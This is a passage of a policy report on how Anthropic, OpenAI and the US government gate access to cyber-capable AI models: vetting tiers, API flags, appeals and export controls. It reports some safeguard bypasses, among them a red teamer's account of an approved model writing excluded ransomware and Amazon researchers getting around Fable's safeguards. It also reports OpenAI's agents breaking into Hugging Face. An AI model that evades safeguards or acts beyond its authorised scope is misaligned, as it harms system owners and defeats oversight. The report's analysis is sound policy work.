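Anthropic distinguishes three ways a company can use Claude to serve clients. In a managed service, the company's staff use Claude and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed, such as a report. In a constrained product, clients use a tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services and, at the Defense tier with data retention on, for constrained products. It doesn't yet accept applications for the third kind, products that let clients prompt the model.

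Without the rule, clients could prompt Mythos through an approved vendor's chatbot, and the vendor's approval would effectively cover people Anthropic had never checked. The distillation campaigns reported in February used resellers in a similar way. Limiting what clients receive follows the same reasoning as Claude Security.

The order of approvals is awkward for a penetration-testing firm, whose main business is testing clients' systems. The firm must first get Red Team Access for internal use, which covers attacks on its own systems, before it can apply for a managed service, which takes about another week. Even if Anthropic meets its target times for both approvals, the firm waits about three weeks before it can use the program for a paying client. It can't safely start early, because serving clients without approval is grounds for removal.

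### Small firms and individuals

The program is free and far more open than Glasswing was, but the Red Team tier favors established companies. A testing firm qualifies for review with one strong proof in its own name, such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of known software flaws. A smaller firm with none of these needs all of the following:

- business registration at least a year old
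- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year

A new firm can't meet the first requirement, however skilled its founders are, and a consultant working alone can't meet the third. Either might do better to find and report a security flaw under the firm's name, because one recent CVE credit can replace the whole list of requirements. This is a sensible alternative, since the credit is public evidence of useful work and costs less than an accreditation.

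Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which is a loss for some of them. Under the old program, van de Meer applied from a private account, and the portal listed basic penetration testing and red teaming among the uses that approval would unlock. A new individual applicant gets a much stronger model but may use it for a narrower range of work. Defense Access lets people confirm that a vulnerability is real, but developing exploits requires the Red Team tier. Bug bounty hunters often have to demonstrate a flaw before anyone will pay for it, so their work could fall under either tier. Existing members keep their old terms for the models they already used.

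Van de Meer's experience also shows why people who don't do offensive security work might apply. In September, Opus 5.5 stopped mid-session and the session switched to Opus 4.8. Van de Meer had no offensive task in mind, and had hit the same block several times while tracing a crash in the FreeBSD operating system. The classifiers examine all of the model's input, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

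Van de Meer then completed a photo ID check and a form, and gave a blog and public profiles as evidence. This was easy for someone with a public record going back to 2003. A capable researcher who works anonymously, or whose past work is all confidential, would have much less to show. Van de Meer still supports the gate, and would have worried more if Anthropic had given everyone such abilities.

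From December 15, Defense applicants also have to stop using static API keys. A large bank probably has an identity system that can issue short-lived tokens instead, but a volunteer who runs a script at home may have to set one up. People who work only in Claude's apps can avoid this setup.

Some small defenders don't need the program. Anthropic's public models can look for flaws in a customer's own source code, and its free OSS Scanner regularly checks open-source projects with the company's strongest models. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program sends engineers and threat research to teams that protect industrial systems, such as power and water systems. These options help people who want finished repairs, but not a small testing firm that has to carry out attacks itself.

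### How reliable is the vetting?

One of the first applicants found the verification easy to pass. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a red teamer's account from April, describes a refusal after a harmless question about settings in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Anthropic approved the red teamer's application within a few days. Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware, which the approval explicitly excluded. The red teamer concluded that the process "wasn't exactly robust" and that the remaining limits were more like suggestions.

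This is one person's test of an older model, and Anthropic has since added evidence requirements and security conditions. But the test points to a difficulty with lifting the block on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers then have to separate permitted attack code from forbidden attack code, which is harder than separating attack code from everything else. Checking the customer's documents more carefully wouldn't improve the classifiers.

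The red teamer compares the program with the checks that banks must run on their customers, which are stricter for riskier customers. The October tiers fit that comparison better than the original form did. The main difference is that the law sets banks' duties, whereas Anthropic wrote its own standard. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of applicants it refuses or how often it catches approved customers misusing their access, so outsiders can't judge whether the standard works.

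Companies have nonetheless begun to advertise their approval. Mondoo, a security vendor that joined under the old program, calls it "an independent read on how a company actually operates". That goes too far, because Anthropic was deciding whether to relax its safeguards for certain uses, not whether Mondoo's products were good. If buyers accept such claims, a firm that Anthropic refuses could lose business as well as access.

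### Anthropic's power to refuse and withdraw

The tiers partly address the complaint that Anthropic was favoring some companies in the security industry over others. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected to a private company deciding alone which critical infrastructure to defend first, even if it was trying to act responsibly. Now any organization can apply and can see most of what Anthropic asks for as evidence.

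Anthropic still has wide discretion to refuse applicants. In early October, it listed reasons for refusal other than the quality of an organization's work. It would consider whether a government could compel the organization to hand over its access, and it would be more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Both concerns are reasonable, but an applicant can't resolve either by sending better documents. Government red teams can still apply, and the current rules list the evidence they need.

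A refused applicant can reapply after seven days and keeps any lower tier of access it already has. Customers who think a classifier has blocked permitted work can ask Anthropic to review the block. But Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a customer's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and the program's help page describes no appeal for customers who lose access.

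Anthropic needs to be able to suspend access immediately, because a compromised red-team account could do serious damage while the parties argued. That does not justify the lack of an appeal afterwards. A testing firm may have signed contracts that assume it can use Mythos, and a mistaken withdrawal could leave it unable to do the work. Promising to explain each withdrawal and have a different reviewer reconsider it would slow Anthropic down very little.

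### The parallel program for biology

The Cyber Verification Program changes only cyber safeguards, so a drug company's approved red team gets the same refusals on biology as any other customer. Biologists who want Mythos 5.2 with fewer biology safeguards must apply through the separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

A drug company that needed both kinds of exemption would therefore have to justify each. Keeping them separate makes sense, because a certificate in penetration testing is no evidence that someone can be trusted with research on pathogens. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 researchers free or discounted seats (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026), but these subscriptions don't replace the review, because Fable's biology safeguards apply to all its users.

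## OpenAI's Daybreak and access switched on per request

Daybreak is OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Both give approved customers fewer refusals on security work, but Daybreak approval has no effect until the customer turns on the access. On the API, this can mean setting a field in every request.

The program began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cyber ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. Automatic classifiers looked for suspicious security work and sent it to the weaker GPT-5.2. Individuals could get the stronger model back by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also mentions an invite-only level for researchers who needed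 more permissive models. OpenAI hoped that very few people would have to join, according to *Cyber Safety*, its guide for users of its programming tool, Codex.

### Verification instead of chosen partners

On April 14, a week after Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to organizations it had selected, OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to rely on clear criteria and strong identity checks, and to automate them over time, so that small defenders could qualify as well as large ones. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, whereas Anthropic had admitted about 50 organizations.

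Willison (2026) called OpenAI's announcement "difficult to follow" in a blog entry with the same title, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*. Part of the difficulty was that the announcement contained two offers. People who passed an ID check run by Persona could get fewer refusals from OpenAI's existing models. GPT-5.4-Cyber, a new model trained to refuse less and to analyze compiled programs, went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. So OpenAI was already applying its principle mainly to the first, weaker offer.

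In May, OpenAI gave organizations that defend critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. With Trusted Access, it wrote one, along with a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the live site and tested it on a local copy. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in that it refused fewer requests, and that it was not much more capable.

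On August 10, OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on general-purpose models for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds the specialized Cyber models and covers authorized penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development.

### What the 95% figure measures

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber with the new tiers, partly because researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused too much. To measure the improvement, it wrote a test of advanced security requests, such as chaining exploits together, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

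| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

In the second row, Blue removed the automatic filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the model completed only half a percentage point more of the requests. Nearly all the refusals on this test therefore came from the model's training, and OpenAI had to train a different model to get rid of them. A penetration tester approved only for Blue would have noticed almost no difference on requests like these. Blue can still help with the defensive work it is meant for, which this test doesn't cover.

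A model can complete a request and still get it wrong, and OpenAI doesn't say how many requests the completion test contained. Its other tests gave mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of turning known flaws into exploits and on another of finding new flaws and judging their severity. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a harder exploit test, although the gap narrowed when the models had more turns. It also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's sometimes shorter, less detailed reports.

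The test provides very little information about misuse because it counts every answer as a success, no matter who might be asking. One of OpenAI's examples asks for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the files that keep people logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. Such a program could help a red team imitate an attack or let a thief take over someone's accounts.

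A model that answers 95% of these requests does little to separate the two, so OpenAI has to rely on vetting and monitoring. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include figures for how often the model refuses plainly criminal requests or how many approved customers OpenAI has caught misusing it, and an outsider would need both to judge how well the vetting and monitoring work.

Vetting customers also doesn't prevent an AI agent from exceeding its instructions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that OpenAI was still investigating how its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber had not been involved, but it urged Daybreak customers to isolate their agents from sensitive systems and use a Codex mode that reviews risky actions before they run.

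### Reduced refusals by model

A customer's tier doesn't determine its safeguards by itself, because OpenAI sets different rules for different models. In early December, OpenAI listed these combinations:

| Model | No Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
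| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only, on the API until February 2027 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI has not extended its Blue tier to some of its newer models. When the tier was created, Blue reduced refusals on the company's flagship model. A customer with only Blue approval now gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who never applied, and must use GPT-6 Sol or an older model to get fewer refusals. In November, OpenAI said it was working on extending Blue to GPT-6 Astra.

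GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, has the strictest conditions. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced in OpenAI's tests. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 with the same tools. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* classifies GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical", one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI released it first to selected Red customers and plans to extend it to the rest. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model was also trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

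These restrictions leave only part of April's principle in place. Anyone in a supported region can still apply for Blue. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI announced in August that both tiers were open to approved individuals. OpenAI's approval criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to measure and probably favors large security vendors. OpenAI is choosing who gets GPT-6 Cyber from among customers that have already passed its checks.

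The retreat is understandable, since GPT-6 Cyber is much better at writing exploits than the models OpenAI had in April. An identity check can show who the customer is, but a mistake about the customer's intentions now does more harm. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have almost swapped positions. Anthropic started with a closed list but now lets individuals apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, while OpenAI, which started by opposing central selection, doesn't let individuals apply for any of its Cyber models.

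### Four conditions on one API call

Suppose the bank with 70 penetration testers also applies for Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the bank fills in a form, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI runs its own checks before deciding on each tier. This review is separate from the organization verification that OpenAI requires for some ordinary models. For Red, the bank must also make its staff log in through single sign-on, its central login system.

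Once OpenAI has approved the bank for Blue and Red, a request gets reduced refusals on a general-purpose model only if all of these conditions hold:

| Condition | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI has approved the organization for the tier | OpenAI |
| Daybreak is on for the project | An owner of the bank's API organization |
| The model supports reduced refusals at that tier | OpenAI |
| The request selects Daybreak, or the model selects it by default | The developer, within OpenAI's rules for the model |

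The approval is an entitlement, and the project setting works like a permission. A project's own administrator can't change the setting. Nobody can turn Daybreak on for the account's default project, so the bank has to create a separate project for security work, as with Anthropic's workspaces. The program must use an API key from that project, and a change to the setting can take about 15 minutes to take effect.

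The developer selects the tier by setting the field access_programs.cyber to "standard", "daybreak_blue" or "daybreak_red". Choosing "daybreak_red" doesn't switch the request to a Cyber model, so the developer has to name that model separately.

One of the bank's testers wants to check whether a website is open to the React flaw and asks for an exploit that runs only on a local test server. OpenAI suggests nearly the same request as a check that a new setup works. The tester sends it twice:

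| | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Approved for Blue and Red | Approved for Blue and Red |
| Project | Security testing, both tiers on | Security testing, both tiers on |
| Model | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| access_programs.cyber | daybreak_blue | Left out |
| Safeguards | Reduced | Standard |

On the first call, GPT-6 Sol will probably write the exploit and test it. On the second, GPT-6.1 Terra may refuse and offer to build a scanner instead, even though the bank has Red approval and the project is set up correctly. GPT-6.1 Terra uses standard safeguards unless the request selects Daybreak.

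Developers can easily make this mistake when updating an older program. Before GPT-6.1 Terra, a request that left the field out got the highest Daybreak tier available to it. A program that had always worked without the field could therefore start getting refusals after a developer changed only the model's name.

A refusal of this kind looks much like one based on the content of the request. OpenAI's *WebSocket events*, part of its API reference, describes one clue: if the API falls back to standard safeguards by itself, the response contains an access_programs field set to null. A request that requires Daybreak access fails with a 403 error if the caller doesn't have it. The bank's developers would do best to set the field in every request, because a clear error is easier to fix than an unexplained refusal.

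OpenAI adds an IP allow-list for GPT-6 Cyber. The bank registers the internet addresses its programs use, and by default OpenAI accepts API requests for the model only from those addresses. If the bank has zero data retention (ZDR) for the project, it generally needs Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for monitoring records that the customer stores.

The IP allow-list is useful because Daybreak projects still use API keys. If a tester published a key by mistake, a stranger couldn't use it to reach GPT-6 Cyber from another network. The list doesn't help if an attacker has taken over one of the bank's machines. Testers who work from home would probably have to send their requests through the bank's network. Anthropic bans API keys in its higher tiers, which also protects customers whose programs run from changing IP addresses.

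OpenAI doesn't list the same requirement for GPT-5.6 Cyber, so someone who stole a key for a Red project might be able to call that model from anywhere until the bank or OpenAI noticed.

### Off by default

OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default in several places. A newly approved organization sees no change until an owner enables it for a project or a group of users. In the Codex app, an approved user must turn on a switch before making a request. For newer models on the API, the developer must set the field.

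This limits reduced safeguards to the work that needs them. The bank's testers also write emails and fix ordinary bugs, and standard safeguards rarely interfere with either. An agent doing those tasks might misunderstand its instructions or read a malicious web page, and standard safeguards would make it less likely to help with an attack. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase the risk from misaligned models as well as from dishonest users.

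The setting gives almost no protection against a dishonest customer or someone with a stolen key, because either can add the field to a request. A security team may also set it once in shared code, so that it applies to everything the team does. Its value depends on people using it selectively, and the bank can't assume they will.

The main drawback is confusion, because approval, project settings, model rules and request fields can each cause an unwanted refusal. Some filters stay on even with Red, and OpenAI warns that it may still block or reroute requests that seem offensive or ambiguous. It also tells customers not to rely on the API's list of available models to check their access, because some Daybreak models don't appear there. A developer who gets a refusal therefore has to work through a long checklist before knowing whether to change the code, ask a colleague or write to OpenAI.

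Keeping reduced safeguards off by default seems right for models that can write working exploits. The silent fallback is harder to defend. OpenAI could keep that default and still return a short notice when an approved project sends a security request without selecting a tier.

### Separate model names on Bedrock

Daybreak reached Amazon Bedrock on August 11. Customers still need OpenAI's approval, as OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) explains, and AWS's permissions can't replace it. On Bedrock, the customer selects a tier by calling a different model name:

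| Access | Model identifier on Bedrock |
|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | openai.gpt-daybreak-blue-5.6-sol |
| Daybreak Red | openai.gpt-5.6-cyber |

OpenAI's own API worked similarly at first. In August, OpenAI told customers to call "gpt-daybreak-blue" or "gpt-daybreak-red", or the models behind those names. Customers could later use the request field to run the same model with or without reduced refusals.

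Separate model names work better with IAM because a policy can match a model's name. The bank could use a service control policy (SCP) to let only its security account call the Daybreak version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while developers in its other accounts call the ordinary version. On OpenAI's API, an owner can restrict Daybreak to certain projects, but within an enabled project, whoever writes the request chooses the tier. Both Bedrock names are available through bedrock-mantle, so the SCP must cover that endpoint.

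A developer on Bedrock also can't lose reduced refusals by forgetting a field. But every new combination of model and tier needs its own name, which somebody has to add to the company's policies. OpenAI lists Bedrock names only for the GPT-5.6 generation, so a bank that wants reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, or wants GPT-6 Cyber, apparently has to use OpenAI directly.

### Hardware keys and lost access

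Individuals approved for Blue need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device they connect to a computer or phone to log in. They must also enable Advanced Account Security, which turns off passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. OpenAI announced in August that it would require the keys from September 1, and later gave existing members until October 1.

OpenAI says the login secret must stay on a physical key, where nobody can copy it to another device. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify, even though it also resists fake login pages. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule for individuals, which will require a phishing-resistant login from December 15 but doesn't specify a physical key.

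The requirement costs little compared with a security certificate, but users risk losing access. Someone who loses every login method has to use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours, and without a key they may lose the account permanently. An individual who falls below the security requirements loses Daybreak and has to verify their identity again, with no guarantee of getting back in. Advanced Account Security is unavailable on employer-managed accounts, so people using those accounts can't join as individuals and need their employer to apply.

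OpenAI removed some individuals from Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologized and asked them to apply again under the current rules, but didn't promise to restore their access. Support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. A public promise of objective criteria is less useful to a freelancer in the middle of a job if nobody can tell them which criterion they failed.

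Customers can also lose access because of how they use a model. If OpenAI's systems detect too much suspicious activity, the API returns a cyber_policy error, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend access. If a company labels its requests with a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Without those identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization. The bank should therefore label its requests by tester, because otherwise one careless tester could cause the other 69 to lose access.

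OpenAI tells customers who think a suspension is wrong to contact support if they need access restored before a seven-day period ends. This appeal is limited, but it is more than Anthropic describes for customers it removes from its program.

### Serving outside customers

Daybreak is for a customer's own security team. The bank can test another company's system if it has explicit permission, but it can't resell its access, build it into a product or let outsiders send requests through it. OpenAI also excludes security services that a company offers to others, so approval for Red doesn't by itself let a penetration-testing firm test its clients' systems.

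The Daybreak Cyber Partner Program makes an exception for approved companies. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists as partners consultancies such as Accenture, IBM and PwC, the testing specialists NCC Group and SpecterOps, and security vendors including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare. Partners can use either tier, depending on the work.

Partnerships take two forms. In one, a vendor builds the models into a product that performs a limited task and returns selected results. In the other, a service firm's trained staff use the models and give the client the results. If the insurer hired NCC Group to test its website, NCC Group's testers could use GPT-5.6 Cyber and send the insurer a report, but the insurer couldn't prompt the model. Anthropic makes almost the same distinction among managed services, constrained products and products that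 let clients prompt the model.

In both programs, keeping the model with the partner prevents a vendor's approval from extending to clients that the developer hasn't vetted. It also leaves one company responsible for confirming that each client owns the system it wants tested.

OpenAI has more freedom in choosing partners than in approving internal teams. A firm submits an interest form, and OpenAI gets in touch if it considers the firm's plans a good fit. It doesn't guarantee admission, model access or a launch date. Anthropic publishes a list of acceptable evidence for small testing firms, but OpenAI's program page has none. So a new firm with excellent testers could pass every identity check and still be unable to use GPT-5.6 Cyber on clients' systems, while its larger competitors could.

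## The US government decides which customers get new models

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. That month the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, so Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. The government then approved lists of customers for both companies.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
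| June 2 | President Trump sets up a voluntary review of new models | Executive order |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic withdraws both | Export control law |
| June 26 | Commerce lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 | Exemption from the June 12 directive |
| June 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers | Government request |
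| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both Claude models | Withdrawal of the directive |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public | None needed |
| July 8 | The government clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | None stated |

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design the review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer that took part would give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

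AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before public release. Under the order they come before release to the partners, and the public usually waits longer, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. If the government took all 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for four weeks, the insurer would wait like this:

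```
September 1    Government gets the model
October 1      Trusted partners get it
October 29     Everyone else gets it

Delay for the insurer = 30 + 28 = 58 days
```

The order does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company left off a partner list can't sue under it.

### The directive of June 12

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a much stronger power, export licensing. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes his letter, which required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", "wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

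Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after releasing the models. Commerce gave it about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

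Cloud companies' customers also lost access to the models. According to InfoQ, AWS told Bedrock users that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for everyone.

### Why Americans lost access as well

Anthropic's explanation is short. It wrote on June 30 that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic didn't explain whether it had considered blocking customers by account, by user or through the clouds. What follows is therefore an inference from how those systems work:

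| Level | What a provider can learn | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Where a company is registered, and sometimes one person's ID | The nationality of everyone else at the company |
| User | A login, and an ID document for the few people it has checked | Often, whether a foreign citizen has the right to live in the US |
| Cloud | The role or key that makes the call | Who is behind the role or key |

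Even a passport wouldn't always have shown whether someone could legally use Fable. The export rules don't count lawful permanent residents of the US as foreign persons, so a French engineer with permanent residence could use it, while a French colleague with the same kind of passport but a temporary visa could not. An internet address wouldn't have shown this either, because it only suggests where someone is.

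Blocking whole companies would have been easier, but it would have removed most large customers. Suppose that 2% of US office workers are foreign persons under the rules and that they are spread evenly. The chance that a team of 100 includes at least one is:

```
Chance of no foreign person     = 0.98^100   = 13%
Chance of at least one          = 100% - 13% = 87%
```

With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have reopened Fable to individuals who showed a US passport. That would have helped the insurer little, because its claims program is not an individual and all its staff read the program's answers. The insurer knows far more about its employees than Anthropic does, and could have enforced a nationality rule through its own gateway. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed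 such internal controls. But Anthropic would have had to trust thousands of customers to apply them correctly, starting that evening.

The government's solution supports this reading. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of institutions and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the exemption, which refers to the entities in an "Annex A". Anthropic then only had to know which accounts belonged to those institutions, as it already did for Project Glasswing.

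### The security case and its critics

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Semafor reports that the government was also worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

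Officials had some reason to be cautious. A week before the release, Anthropic itself knew of no safeguards that were strong enough, and Fable's safeguards were the only thing keeping the public from using Mythos's skill at writing exploits. An official who heard that someone had bypassed those safeguards could not know that evening how much further a foreign intelligence service might get with the same method.

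Anthropic replied that the trick revealed nothing special. The trick had led Fable to find flaws in a particular body of code and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the test with older and weaker models, every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing center later agreed that Fable's safeguards had been extraordinarily strong even before Anthropic improved them.

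Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis. This is an informed opinion rather than a survey finding. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no technical details to respond to.

A ban on foreigners was also a poor remedy for a weak safeguard. If Anthropic could have applied it precisely, American criminals could have kept using the bypass while a hospital in Canada lost the model. The ban makes more sense as a response to the fear of foreign intelligence, but a competent intelligence service would use a false American identity, much as the labs that distilled Claude used fraudulent accounts. Anthropic dealt with Amazon's finding by training a new classifier while the models were offline.

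When the models returned, Commerce released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, four days before Fable 5. That order makes sense if the government trusted known customers more than software safeguards, which is the basic argument for an approval gate. But here the gate left ordinary users without Fable 5, whose protections were much stronger than those on the version the approved institutions had.

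### Is an answer from a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act lets it set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation under that act lets it tell a particular company by letter that the company needs a license because an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

The second provision applies to a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick used it against every foreigner. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this unprecedented.

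It is also unclear whether export rules cover API access at all. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but the rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, and someone who calls a model through an API receives only its answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release of the model. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce didn't already have it.

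The government's best reply is probably that, because of distillation, giving someone access to Claude's answers transfers some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the program as this kind of export. Distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code, but the comparison shows that the mere possibility of extraction has not been enough to make something this kind of export before.

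Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive overturned. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, which probably made the case much less urgent but didn't settle whether the directive was lawful, so the department could issue a similar one. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

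### Who was a trusted partner?

OpenAI's new models never went offline, because OpenAI held them back before launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government asked the company to start with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to Park, in *The Federal Gate*, chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public wording could mean only that it gave officials the partners' names.

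About 20 customers got in. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that they used the models through Bedrock.

OpenAI cited no law that obliged it to agree. It called the arrangement a short-term step toward a broad release, and argued that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in selling the model sooner, but its point about defenders is fair, since companies can't use the model to fix their software until they have access to it.

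The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the preview began, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The models went on general sale later that month.

Neither group of customers knew in advance how to qualify:

| Model | Approved customers | Who chose them | Published names or criteria |
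|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More than 100 US institutions | Commerce set the final list | None |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 | The government approved each one | None |
| Later covered models | Not known | Developer and government together, under the June order | None by September |

*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that it was unclear which companies had been selected for Mythos. The June order contains no procedure for customers to apply or appeal.

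In mid-July the arrangement seemed likely to become permanent. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, cited two unnamed people who said that the administration was now choosing which companies could use new models. Quartz (2026) linked this to Gold Eagle, a new program to coordinate repairs of software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, wrote that even the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval. A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approved private companies' releases, but the denial did not cover choosing early customers, which is a separate decision.

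The government finished its framework for the voluntary review in early August and planned to show the details only to the companies taking part (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the contents, based on accounts from people briefed on them. During the 30-day review, a developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, and it was unclear who the trusted partners would be.

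The framework also covers only closed models, which exempts the ones the government would find hardest to withdraw.

By September, companies badly wanted trusted partner status but did not know how to get it, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

### Foreign customers and smaller firms

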